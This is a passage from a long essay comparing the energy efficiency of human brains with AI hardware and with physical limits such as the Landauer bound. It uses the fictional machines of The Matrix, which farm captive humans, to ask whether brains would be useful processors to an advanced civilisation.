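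Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals, cause a larger disagreement. They can combine signals on the way to the cell body and produce spikes of their own, but the simplest models treat them only as carriers. In 2020 the neuroscientist David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to predict the behaviour of a detailed computer model of a single neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They needed a network seven layers deep, which Carlsmith calculates would take about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to run. For a brain of 10¹¹ neurons, that comes to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. When the team removed the effects of one type of receptor from the model neuron, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough.

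Carlsmith finds this result interesting but doesn't treat it as strong evidence. A more thorough search might find a smaller network that works, and the team set a high standard by predicting both the neuron's voltage and its individual spikes very precisely. Also, the computation needed to predict a system doesn't show how much useful computation the system can do. For example, predicting a hurricane can take a supercomputer, but no one can use a hurricane to do a supercomputer's work.

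The shape of a dendrite may also limit how much computation it can add. In Carlsmith's example, a simple model of a neuron with 1,000 inputs adds them up and applies one further step to the total, which takes 1,010 FLOPs. If the inputs first go through ten branches, each with a further step of its own, the model needs 1,120 FLOPs. Even with as many branches as inputs, the total would rise only about elevenfold. But this argument assumes that the computer is already processing every input at every moment. If it does arithmetic only when a spike arrives, and the branches need constant updating, the branches could still multiply the total by 100 or 1,000.

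In *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, Ma and Guo (2025) propose that the brain's basic unit of information is a sphere of grouped neurons, and calculate that a brain built from such spheres could perform 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At 20 W, that is about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per joule. They conclude that the brain reaches 79% of the efficiency that the Landauer limit allows, roughly 100 million times that of the latest chips. The figures are predicted from a proposed design rather than measured in a brain. They are also hard to reconcile with a 1998 estimate, cited by Carlsmith, that synapses and neurons use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the physical minimum energy.

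All these figures measure how hard it is for a computer to imitate a brain. Brains are much less efficient at doing a computer's work. Someone who takes a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers in their head uses 1,200 joules of brain energy, and even the cheapest pocket calculator uses far less. Neither comparison gives a definitive measure of a brain's efficiency, but the machines would have little use for operations that matter only for imitating a brain.

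### Synaptic operations and AI chips

A simpler approach is to count each signal that crosses a synapse as one operation, roughly equivalent to one multiply-accumulate (MAC), a multiplication followed by an addition, in an artificial network. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) does this with an average firing rate of 0.7 spikes per second. At that rate, a 20 W brain with 10¹⁴ synapses performs 7 × 10¹³ synaptic operations per second, or 3.5 trillion per joule. With 10¹⁵ synapses, the figure is 35 trillion per joule.

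Olin-Ammentorp compared this range with a survey of 170 AI accelerators, chips designed for running neural networks. Most fell below the range's lower figure of 3.5 trillion. Some that calculate with short 4-bit or 8-bit numbers came close to that figure or exceeded it.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) puts the brain much further ahead, at 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude more efficient than AI hardware in sustained use. Sharma assumes the brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on 20 W, or 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. For chips, Sharma assumes 10¹² FLOPs per joule, well below the manufacturers' peak figures, to allow for memory, networking, cooling and idle time. These figures give a ratio of 50 to 5,000, or 1.7 to 3.7 orders of magnitude, slightly more than Sharma states.

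Sharma's and Olin-Ammentorp's estimates differ mostly because they define an operation differently. If we keep Sharma's figure for chips but use Olin-Ammentorp's count for the brain, the brain's lead shrinks to between 3.5 and 35 times. Sharma explains that the low end of the 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ range counts only spikes crossing synapses, and that the estimate grows when researchers add processing in dendrites and slower chemical signals. Even 10¹⁵ signals a second is somewhat generous, since it requires the highest estimate of the number of synapses and an average of one spike per second at each.

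The synaptic count gives a fairer comparison with chips, because a FLOP is also just one simple step in a larger calculation. It may underrate the brain if the timing of signals within a synapse or dendrite turns out to be important. Neuroscientists can't yet say how much of that detail a brain needs to think.

### The newest chips, with their overheads

An AI chip's efficiency depends heavily on how many bits it uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise, but the chip uses less energy to multiply them and has less data to move. Research suggests that synapses are not very precise either. Olin-Ammentorp uses an estimate of 4.7 bits of information per synapse, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough to imitate one. A chip's 4-bit and 8-bit speeds are therefore the best to compare with a brain.

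NVIDIA lists its newest AI chip, Rubin, at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers and 35 × 10¹⁵ with 4-bit numbers. It also advertises 50 × 10¹⁵ for running trained models in 4-bit format, but the chip reaches that speed only on networks with many zeros, where it can skip multiplications by zero. Sharma puts the chip's power at 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, so 2 kilowatts is a reasonable estimate.

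A chip also needs supporting equipment, much as a brain needs a heart and lungs. Epoch AI estimates that the rest of the server, including its ordinary processors, storage and internal connections, multiplies the power requirement by 1.53. Other computing equipment multiplies it by another 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses by another 1.4. In total, the data centre uses 2.44 watts for every watt used by the AI chips. The estimate is for the previous generation of NVIDIA systems at peak load, so it is only approximate for Rubin.

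The last column of the table halves the FLOP figures because manufacturers count a multiplication and an addition as two FLOPs, while one synaptic operation represents both.

| Rubin number format | Trillion FLOPs per joule, chip alone | Trillion FLOPs per joule, with data-centre overhead | Trillion multiply-adds per joule, with overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 8-bit | 8.8 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
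| 4-bit | 17.5 | 7.2 | 3.6 |

Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule on its own, or 0.7 to 7 trillion including the rest of the body's energy use. When overheads are included for both the brain and the chip, Rubin's 4-bit and 8-bit figures fall within the brain's range.

This comparison still favours the chip, because it compares the chip's peak speed with the brain's ordinary activity. AI chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If Rubin averaged 40% of its peak, it would perform about 1.4 trillion multiply-adds per joule with 4-bit numbers and 0.7 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Counting the whole body's energy use, a brain would then be between half and five times as efficient as Rubin using 4-bit numbers, and between one and ten times as efficient as Rubin using 8-bit numbers.

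NVIDIA's own figures for a complete site imply about twice as many FLOPs per joule as the table gives. It describes a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips and a total of 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in 4-bit format, which works out to 14 trillion FLOPs per joule. But this leaves only 2.5 kilowatts for each chip and everything that supports it, and the design relies on power-management software. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), an NVIDIA blog post, says this software can fit up to 40% more chips into the same power budget. The chips probably can't all run at full speed at once on that budget, so 14 trillion is best read as an upper limit.

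A brain is competitive with the best current hardware in operations per joule, and it may be well ahead if synapses and dendrites perform more operations than the simple count includes. This measure alone is therefore not enough to make the case against using humans as processors.

### How fast chips are improving

Epoch AI found in 2024 that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips had doubled about every two years, a gain of 40% a year. Its topic page *AI energy use*, with entries up to September 2026, still gives the same rate. At that pace, a tenfold improvement takes about seven years. Olin-Ammentorp extrapolates from similar trends that a digital multiplication could use no more energy than a synaptic operation within the next decade.

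Much of the recent improvement has come from using shorter numbers. With 16-bit numbers, the H100 of 2022 performs 1.4 trillion FLOPs per joule, and Rubin, four years later, performs about 2 trillion. That is a gain of roughly 40%, whereas the historical trend would have predicted almost a fourfold increase. Rubin's 4-bit figure is more than twelve times the H100's 16-bit figure, but chipmakers can't shorten numbers much further, since a number needs at least one bit.

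The useful work a data centre gets from a joule has risen much faster. Koparkar reports that Rubin systems deliver up to 30 times as much text per megawatt as NVIDIA's previous generation. NVIDIA measured this by running an AI model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on recorded sessions of AI agents writing software. The gain comes largely from faster memory, better connections between chips and software that avoids repeating work. Sharma finds that Rubin performs no more operations per joule than its predecessor, so more efficient arithmetic can't explain it.

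The International Energy Agency reports in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that the energy needed for each AI task is falling at a rate unprecedented in the history of energy. Total consumption is still rising because more people use AI and because agents, which work through many steps on their own, need more energy than chatbots.

### Energy per word

The same number of operations can produce very different amounts of useful work, so it makes sense to compare brains and chips by their output. Olin-Ammentorp does this for language. People in conversation speak about 200 words a minute, or one word every 0.3 seconds, so a 20 W brain uses 6 joules per word, or 30 joules if the rest of the body is included.

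Large language models process text in pieces called tokens, and Olin-Ammentorp counts two tokens to a word. The data come from a public benchmark of the energy use of twelve models on NVIDIA's H100 and B200 chips. The models used less energy per word than the estimate for humans, a statistically significant difference. Benchmarks of this kind often measure only the AI chips. If this one did, including the data centre's overhead would multiply the models' figures by about two and a half.

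The 6 joules counted toward speech also cover seeing, hearing, keeping the body upright and regulating its temperature. Including these activities may seem unfair, but Olin-Ammentorp replies that they aren't optional. The machines couldn't switch them off to save power either, although a person in a pod would have less to see and no need to stand. Speech also conveys only around ten bits per second, so energy per word is a poor measure of how much computing the brain does.

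The models' advantage depends on how their operators run them. A language model has to read its weights from memory each time it produces a token, and reading them takes a lot of energy. Operators spread this cost by batching, which means processing requests from many users at once so that each reading of the weights serves all of them. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as

E = m + k/b

where b is the number of requests in the batch, m is the energy that each request needs for itself, and k is the energy for loading the weights, which all the requests share. Suppose that loading the weights takes 10 joules and each request adds 0.1. A single user would then need 10.1 joules per token, but with 100 users the figure would fall to 0.2 joules each.

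Larger batches make each user wait longer for the next token. They also need more memory, which is scarce on AI chips. The largest of the 170 accelerators in the survey holds 288 gigabytes. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a brain's synapses store between 59 and 590 terabytes, or 200 to 2,000 times as much. A brain responds quickly and efficiently while serving only one person. It also learns as it works, whereas a language model normally learns in a separate and expensive training phase.

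The need for batching matters most to a robot that has to react quickly on its own, with no other requests to batch with its own. It would matter much less to a civilisation of machines large enough to farm people, which would presumably have millions of calculations to run at any moment and could batch them as data centres do now.

### Energy per finished task

A finished task is a better unit than a word, because people care about the result and not the number of words. Ostrovsky (2026) estimates in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an Epoch AI guide, that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy for developing the model. That is 2,160 joules, enough to run a brain for 108 seconds or a whole person for 22. Someone typing at 40 words a minute would produce 72 words in 108 seconds and 14 or 15 in 22. A chatbot's answer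 is often longer than that, so for ordinary questions a chatbot usually uses less energy than a person writing the same answer.

Other estimates are lower still. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, finds that the figures for a typical text query have converged on around 0.3 watt-hours, which would run a brain for less than a minute.

The chatbot's advantage comes from needing few operations. Ostrovsky puts the arithmetic for one reply at around 100 trillion calculations. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, a figure in the middle of Carlsmith's range, it does that many in a tenth of a second, far less time than anyone needs to write a paragraph. Dividing 100 trillion calculations by 2,160 joules gives fewer than 50 billion per joule, far below the chips' rated efficiency, because some of the energy went into developing the model and much of the rest goes to moving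 data and running the building. The chatbot is therefore quite inefficient by the standards of the previous comparisons, but it still uses less energy to finish the job.

A person's 20 W also powers abilities that a text query doesn't test. *NeuroAI and Beyond* makes this point in arguing that brains do far more varied work on the same power. Sharma goes further and writes that a cortex outperforms several hundred to several thousand watts of AI hardware at the same pattern-recognition task. But Sharma bases this claim on the estimated operation counts and describes no experiment that measured the energy a person and a machine used on the same task. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) makes a narrower case for the brain, based on how little energy it uses to learn and adapt over a lifetime.

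Agents use much more energy than chatbots. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) cites an IEA estimate of around 50 watt-hours for an agent's task that involves extended reasoning, counting only the AI chips. Multiplying by Epoch AI's overhead factor of 2.44 gives 122 watt-hours, enough to run a brain for six hours or a whole person for about an hour and a quarter. Whether we count the brain alone or the whole body, a person would use less energy than the agent if the task took them half an hour, and more if it took a full working day.

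Energy per word is a poor guide to an agent's efficiency, because most of the agent's processing never appears in its answer. Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* describes the log of one user whose coding agent processed 3.2 billion tokens in eight weeks. The user saw only about 0.4% of them. Most of the rest came from the agent re-reading its working memory at every step. Re-reading a stored token takes much less energy than processing a new one (the log's author assumes a tenth as much), but an estimate based only on the visible text would still miss most of the work.

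The energy total for a task should also include the energy used in failed attempts and in human checking, whether an AI agent or a person does the work. Low energy use per attempt is therefore an advantage only if the attempt usually succeeds.

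## How much more efficient engineered hardware could become

Brains and the newest chips perform roughly the same number of operations per joule, but only chips improve every few years. A machine civilisation choosing between them would also care about the best hardware it could eventually build. Physics sets a minimum energy for any computation that erases information, and practical hardware needs a good deal more.

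### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat, in joules:

k_B × T × ln 2

Here T is the temperature in kelvins, k_B is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.693. Before erasure, the memory could hold a 0 or a 1. Afterwards it always holds a 0, so it has fewer possible states and its entropy, a measure of disorder, has fallen. Total entropy can't fall, by the second law of thermodynamics, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the memory loses, which they do by absorbing heat.

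*Landauer's Principle* (2016) calls the result somewhat disputed, but experimenters have tested it directly. Physics World describes an experiment in which a tiny bead in water could sit in either of two wells, representing 0 and 1. The researchers erased the bit by lowering the barrier between the wells, tilting them so that the bead moved to the chosen side, and raising the barrier again. They tracked the bead with a high-speed camera and averaged the heat over hundreds of runs. Another Physics World article explains that erasing slowly keeps the heat close to the limit, although a single erasure can release much more.

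At body temperature, 310 K, the limit is 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ J per bit erased. A brain running on 20 W could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Olin-Ammentorp counted between 7 × 10¹³ and 7 × 10¹⁴ synaptic signals per second, so the limit would allow roughly 10 to 100 million erasures per signal.

Carlsmith discussed this calculation with the physicist David Wolpert, as recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020*. Wolpert accepted it as a rough upper bound but expected it to overstate the brain's computing substantially, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon, the fibre that carries its spikes. Some biology is far more efficient. A paper he had recently co-authored found that ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in cells, come within about two orders of magnitude of the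 limit.

### Why a useful operation costs more

A useful operation erases more than one bit. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, puts the loss at between N and N log N bits for arithmetic on N-bit numbers. For 10-bit numbers that is 10 to 33 bits, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ J at room temperature. (Takahashi gives 10⁻¹⁸ J, which is about ten times what the formula implies.)

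A computer also has to protect its bits from thermal noise, the random jostling of atoms and electrons. If an energy barrier of height E separates 0 from 1, noise carries a bit over it with a probability of roughly e^(−E/k_BT) at each opportunity. At room temperature, a barrier of 0.1 electronvolts (1 eV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ J) would fail about one time in fifty. At 1 eV the failure rate drops to around 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is still not negligible in a chip whose transistors together switch more than 10¹⁸ times a second. That 1 eV is about 56 times the Landauer limit, and ordinary chips turn all of it into heat whenever they change the bit.

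The chip then has to move the result. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects typical energies for events in modern processors. The last column compares them with the Landauer limit for one bit at room temperature.

| Event | Energy | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ J | 35,000 to 35 million |
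| One 16-bit floating-point operation | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ J | 50 million |
| Sending one bit across the chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ J | 200 million |
| Reading one bit from main memory | 5 × 10⁻¹² J | 1.7 billion |
| Sending one bit off the chip | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ J | 350 million to 3.5 billion |

Fetching a single 16-bit number from main memory thus takes over 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic on it.

### How far conventional chips can go

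Ho and colleagues wanted to know how efficient CMOS chips could ever become. CMOS is the transistor technology behind nearly all of today's processors. Their model adds the energy lost in switching transistors to the energy lost in charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × W × V²

| Quantity | Range for an ideal future chip |
|---|---|
| Q, heat from one transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J |
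| N, switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| C, capacitance of a metre of wire (charge stored per volt) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
| L, average length of a wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| W, wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The lowest value of N is for a bare 4-bit multiplier, which needs about 300 transistors, perhaps a tenth of which switch at any step. The highest value allows for control circuits and other overheads. Theorists have calculated that a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but Ho and colleagues doubted that complex logic would work so close to the noise and set their minimum at 0.1 volts. They left out leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when nothing is switching, because it is small in the best modern designs.

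With the middle value of every range (on a logarithmic scale), each half of the formula comes to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ J, which would allow about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew thousands of random combinations of values and got a typical result of 4.7 × 10¹⁵. Their result is lower because a single unfavorable value can make one half of the formula much larger than the other. The uncertainty is about a factor of five in either direction.

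They assumed that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits, so the limit for 16-bit numbers is sixteen times lower than for 4-bit numbers, at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. NVIDIA's H100 then performed 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, which left room for a 207-fold improvement. They gave even odds that progress would stop before that point.

Chips have since achieved only a little of this possible improvement. Rubin's 16-bit figure of 2 trillion operations per joule leaves a factor of about 145. Its 4-bit figure leaves about 270, because the model assumes that moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers raises efficiency sixteenfold, while Rubin gains less than ninefold. At Epoch AI's historical rate of 40% a year, chips would reach the limit in 15 to 17 years. That rate is not a safe assumption, because 16-bit arithmetic has improved far more slowly since the H100.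 Another reason for doubt is that the industry roadmap Ho and colleagues cite forecasts no fall in wire capacitance over 15 years, and expects transistor gate spacing to shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037.

### The dispute over the brain

In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. He argued that this was because a brain must pump thousands of ions (charged atoms) in and out of every stretch of axon and dendrite before it can fire again. The researcher Jacob Cannell disputes this estimate in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), relying on his earlier essay *Brain Efficiency*. Both writers were arguing about how suddenly AI might overtake people. An AI that matched a brain could go on to design vastly better hardware if brains are wasteful, but it couldn't get much more computation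 from each joule if they are already near the limit.

Cannell assumes that a bit needs 0.1 to 1 eV to be usable despite noise. He then treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and counts that energy for every tile a bit passes through. By this estimate, the brain would need about 1 W for reliable signalling, given roughly a billion metres of wiring carrying 10 bits per second.

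The last step is the synapse, which Cannell models as an analogue multiplier. An analogue device represents a number by a physical amount, such as how many ions cross a membrane, and this amount varies randomly. A count of n ions typically varies by about the square root of n, so telling 256 levels apart (8 bits) takes around 256², or 65,000, ions. Cannell uses 100,000 ions at 0.1 eV each, which comes to between 0.1 and 1 W across all the brain's synapses. Together, the wires and synapses need 1.1 to 2 W, while a brain uses 20 W. Cannell, who assumes the brain uses 10 W, concludes that it is probably within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

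DaemonicSigil, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, objects in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that a computer can recover most of the energy that protects a bit from noise, and lose only the Landauer minimum even when it erases very reliably. Cannell replied that every conventional computer throws that energy away, and that the minimum applies only to erasures that are infinitely slow or fail half the time. The bead experiment supports DaemonicSigil on the physics, because the researchers lowered the barrier before erasing, so its full height didn't determine the heat. But they also worked slowly, and Cannell is right about the chips that people know how to make. The two positions differ by a factor of about 50 in how efficient hardware could become.

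Cannell's case is weakest on wires. The physicist Steven Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, points out that moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. All the data on Earth travels around the sun each year using almost none. Chips waste energy in their wires because transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably and the wires run at the same voltage, although 0.7 millivolts would be enough to carry a signal above the noise. The loss grows with the square of the voltage, so the wires lose about 500,000 times more energy than they would at the lower voltage. Byrnes lists several ways to avoid this, including microscopic voltage converters and mechanical switches, but doubts they will reach commercial chips soon.

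A real cable can send a bit using less than a hundredth of the energy Cannell gives as the minimum, even at the low end of his range, which is about 10 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁴ J) per bit per millimetre. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) calculates that 100 metres of rigid coaxial cable, given one watt of signal, loses 906 milliwatts as heat and can carry 160 billion bits per second. The loss is therefore less than 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

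Cannell replies that thick cables save energy by taking up space, which neither a brain nor a chip can spare. He regretted calling his limit fundamental and described it instead as a trade-off between size, speed and energy. His figure is close to what the wires in today's chips use, but Byrnes considers this a coincidence, since Byrnes's own formula gives roughly the same figure without implying any limit. Cannell also treats it as evidence that axons with a fatty insulating sheath use about as much energy per bit as copper wires on chips over the same distance, although evolution and engineers developed them separately. But the axons' efficiency may reflect only the limits of biological parts. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that human axons may already be at or close to their physical limit, but that limit applies to membranes with ion channels, which chip designers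 don't have to use.

In the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), Yudkowsky asked how a brain could be anywhere near the limit of efficiency when each synaptic signal takes about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules and thousands of ions, all of which the cells must then pump back. Cannell replied that a precise analogue multiplication needs that many particles, and that his predicted 100,000 matches estimates of how many ions cross the membrane. Yudkowsky objected that a different device might do the same job with fewer.

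DaemonicSigil makes that objection specific. An 8-bit digital multiplication has a theoretical minimum below 0.32 eV, compared with thousands of eV for Cannell's analogue version. But no one can build a multiplier that efficient, and Cannell's figure fits conventional chips surprisingly well. Scaled to 8 bits, the limit from Ho and colleagues is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ J for a multiplication and an addition together, compared with 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ J for Cannell's synapse. The close agreement is partly luck, given the uncertainties, but it suggests that he was not far wrong about the energy needed for 8-bit arithmetic.

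Cannell may be wrong that synapses need 8 bits of precision. The measurements he cites average around 5 bits, and each bit fewer cuts the required number of ions by a factor of four, so a 5-bit synapse would need 1/64 as much energy as an 8-bit one. But he argues that learning requires more precision than using what has been learned, and that the largest, most precise synapses account for most of the total energy.

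**Size.** A smaller brain would have shorter wires and use less energy. Cannell argues that it would overheat, and calculates that a brain a tenth as wide giving off the same power would reach about 1,180 K. But this calculation assumes that the brain cools by radiating heat, and real brains cool mainly through their blood. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, a reader calculated that fast-flowing water in channels with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres could carry away 400 megawatts. Cannell doubts that cooling scales so well in a small device, and pumping takes energy. Still, his temperature figure doesn't rule out a smaller design.

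The prize contest didn't settle the question, because its organiser, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, rewarded new technical arguments whether or not they were correct. Four critics won $150 each, partly funded by Cannell himself. The winners included Byrnes, DaemonicSigil and Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the study of CMOS limits. Oldenziel, who describes himself as a layman, had given a talk on Cannell's views before the contest and came out of it "much more skeptical".

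### Two different limits

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the brain with different things. Yudkowsky's estimate is plausible when the brain is compared with the Landauer limit. A brain half a million times less efficient than the limit could still perform around 10¹⁶ bit erasures per second, or 20 to 200 for each synaptic signal, which is plenty for low-precision arithmetic by Takahashi's formula. But the estimate doesn't show that anyone could build a computer half a million times more efficient than the brain, and in his replies Cannell claimed only that the brain is near the limit for conventional hardware.

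We can check that narrower claim against Ho and colleagues' limit for conventional chips. If each synaptic operation counts as two FLOPs, their limit is 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule with 4-bit numbers and 5.9 × 10¹⁴ with 8-bit numbers. Olin-Ammentorp's figure for the brain alone is 3.5 × 10¹² to 3.5 × 10¹³. The best possible conventional chip would therefore be about 70 to 700 times as efficient as a brain if synapses work at 4 bits, and 17 to 170 times if they work at 8. Cannell's single order of magnitude is near the low end of this range. He could still be right if synapses and dendrites do much more than the simple count includes. At Carlsmith's highest estimate of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the brain would match the limit for 4-bit chips.

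### Reversible computing

All the limits for conventional chips assume that the chip discards information and energy at every step. An ordinary AND gate, for instance, turns two bits into one, and its inputs can't be recovered from an output of 0. A reversible computer uses gates whose inputs can always be recovered from their outputs. It doesn't have to erase information along the way, and in principle it can recover most of the energy it puts into each signal.

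Wolpert thinks reversible computing saves no energy in the end. A reversible computer has to store a record of its steps, and erasing that record to make room for the next job uses as much energy as the machine saved. The physicist Charles Bennett published a well-known way around this in 1973. The computer copies out its answer and then runs backwards, which clears the record without erasing it. The machine still has to erase old answers eventually, but these are usually tiny compared with the record of the work that produced them.

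The practical obstacles to reversible computing are more serious. Running steps backwards takes time and extra memory, and the machine must run slowly to lose little energy. Noise also builds up in a computer that never discards anything, and correcting the errors means erasing bits. Cannell expects reversible machines to be large and extremely sensitive to heat and cosmic rays, and thinks they might work well only in cold places away from the Earth's surface. He still accepts that they could eventually be more energy-efficient than the brain. His argument for the brain's efficiency covers computers that people can build now or in the foreseeable future, while the machines in *The Matrix* have had about two centuries to develop better ones.

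### What the machines would gain

If Cannell is right and the machines never get reversible computing to work, their best chips might do ten or twenty times as much computation per joule as a brain alone, and real products usually fall well short of such limits. The machines would save little energy by replacing brains, but they could still run their hardware much faster and copy a trained mind at will. They might even accept hardware less efficient than a brain. Byrnes notes that the electricity for a computer using 1,000 times as much power as a brain would still cost less per hour than his local minimum wage.

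If Cannell is wrong, brains become a poor use of energy once hardware matures. Keeping one captive person alive takes about 100 W. At the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimate for 4-bit chips, and with today's data-centre overheads, the same 100 W could power the synaptic operations of 140 to 1,400 brains.

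## Getting useful computation out of a brain

A brain's operations are useful to the machines only if they can choose what it computes. The owner of an ordinary processor can load any program, feed in data and collect results quickly, repeat a calculation exactly, copy a finished program to other chips, and connect thousands of chips to share one job. Anyone who compares brains with processors by operations per joule is assuming that brains can do all of this too, but they do some of these things slowly and others not at all.

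### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate how much information passes through a person who is doing something as fast as they can. They count the different actions the person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task. Someone who picks one of 1,024 equally likely actions each second has a rate of 10 bits per second, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰.

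Their main example is a skilled typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the rate is

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Slow fingers might explain this figure, so Zheng and Meister also looked at blindfolded speedcubing, which separates perception from movement. Competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record holder memorised the arrangement in roughly 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Other activities give similar results.

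| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (average of 17 languages) | 39 |
| Recognising objects shown for half a second | 30–50 |

Ten is therefore a round figure for a range of about 5 to 50. Angle accepts a ceiling of 50 in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, published on the website of Paradromics, a brain-implant company that has reason to prefer a higher number.

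Zheng and Meister answer several objections. Photographic memory doesn't imply a higher rate, because people who had it would win every memory contest, and the champions manage only about 10 bits per second. An artist famous for drawing cities after a single helicopter flight took in about 4 bits per second if he correctly recalled 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, after 45 minutes in the air. Our vision is blurred a few degrees from the centre of gaze, and we notice little outside our attention, even though most of us feel that we see a whole scene in sharp detail.

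The brain may absorb much more information without our noticing. Zheng and Meister respond by pointing to an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. Learning that the world contains mostly vertical lines takes only about two bits. This answer is weaker than the others because it shows only that one kind of unconscious learning needs little information.

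Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that the measure leaves out the work of carrying out a choice. Someone turning one face of a Rubik's cube makes a simple choice, but their brain and body also have to position the fingers, steady the grip and correct the movement by touch. None of this adds to the count, although a robot's computer would have to work it all out. A brain can therefore do an enormous amount of computing and still have a measured rate of 10 bits per second, but the machines would get very little of that computing as output.

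### Reading the brain directly

The machines might get more by connecting directly to the brain. An implanted brain-computer interface records electrical activity through electrodes, and software translates it into text or movement. Zheng and Meister cite an implant from 2021 that let a paralysed person write by imagining handwriting, at 90 characters a minute or 1.5 bits per second. An implant from 2023 decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits per second if counted like typing. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, reported in 2024 that its first patient could control a cursor at 8 bits per second.

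A hand using a computer mouse is about as fast as Neuralink's implant, though the tests differ too much to rank the two. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) measured the mouse at roughly 5 to 6 bits per second and a headband that needs no surgery at less than 0.5. All these devices fall within or below the range for ordinary behaviour.

More electrodes would record more neural activity, and Jiang expects real gains from this at first, mostly from fewer errors and less delay. After that, the speed depends on how quickly the person decides what to do next. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk, who wants a high-bandwidth link between brains and AI, would communicate through his own implant at about 10 bits per second and could just as well use a telephone. Jiang is more cautious because all the existing measurements come from people using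 their bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of thought that never reaches the hands or mouth.

A speech implant has to distinguish what its user wants to say from words that merely cross their mind, but machine captors could ignore the person's wishes and read everything. That would give them a lot of data. Zheng and Meister estimate that the cones in one eye, the cells that detect colour, take in 1.6 billion bits per second, and that the optic nerve can transmit up to 100 million. A single neuron in the cortex conveys around 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person does.

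Most of this activity serves the brain's own tasks, such as finding edges in an image or keeping the body upright. Machines that tapped the visual cortex would get a good image recogniser that works at human speed on scenes human eyes evolved to see. They would have to change what the neurons compute to get anything else.

### Slow parts

Neurons in the cortex typically fire a few times a second at most. Even a neuron driven hard needs about a millisecond for each spike, and a chip running at two billion cycles per second completes two million cycles in that time. Signals in the brain also travel slowly. At 10 metres per second, a spike takes 15 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres, while a pulse of light in an optical cable travels 3,000 kilometres in the same time.

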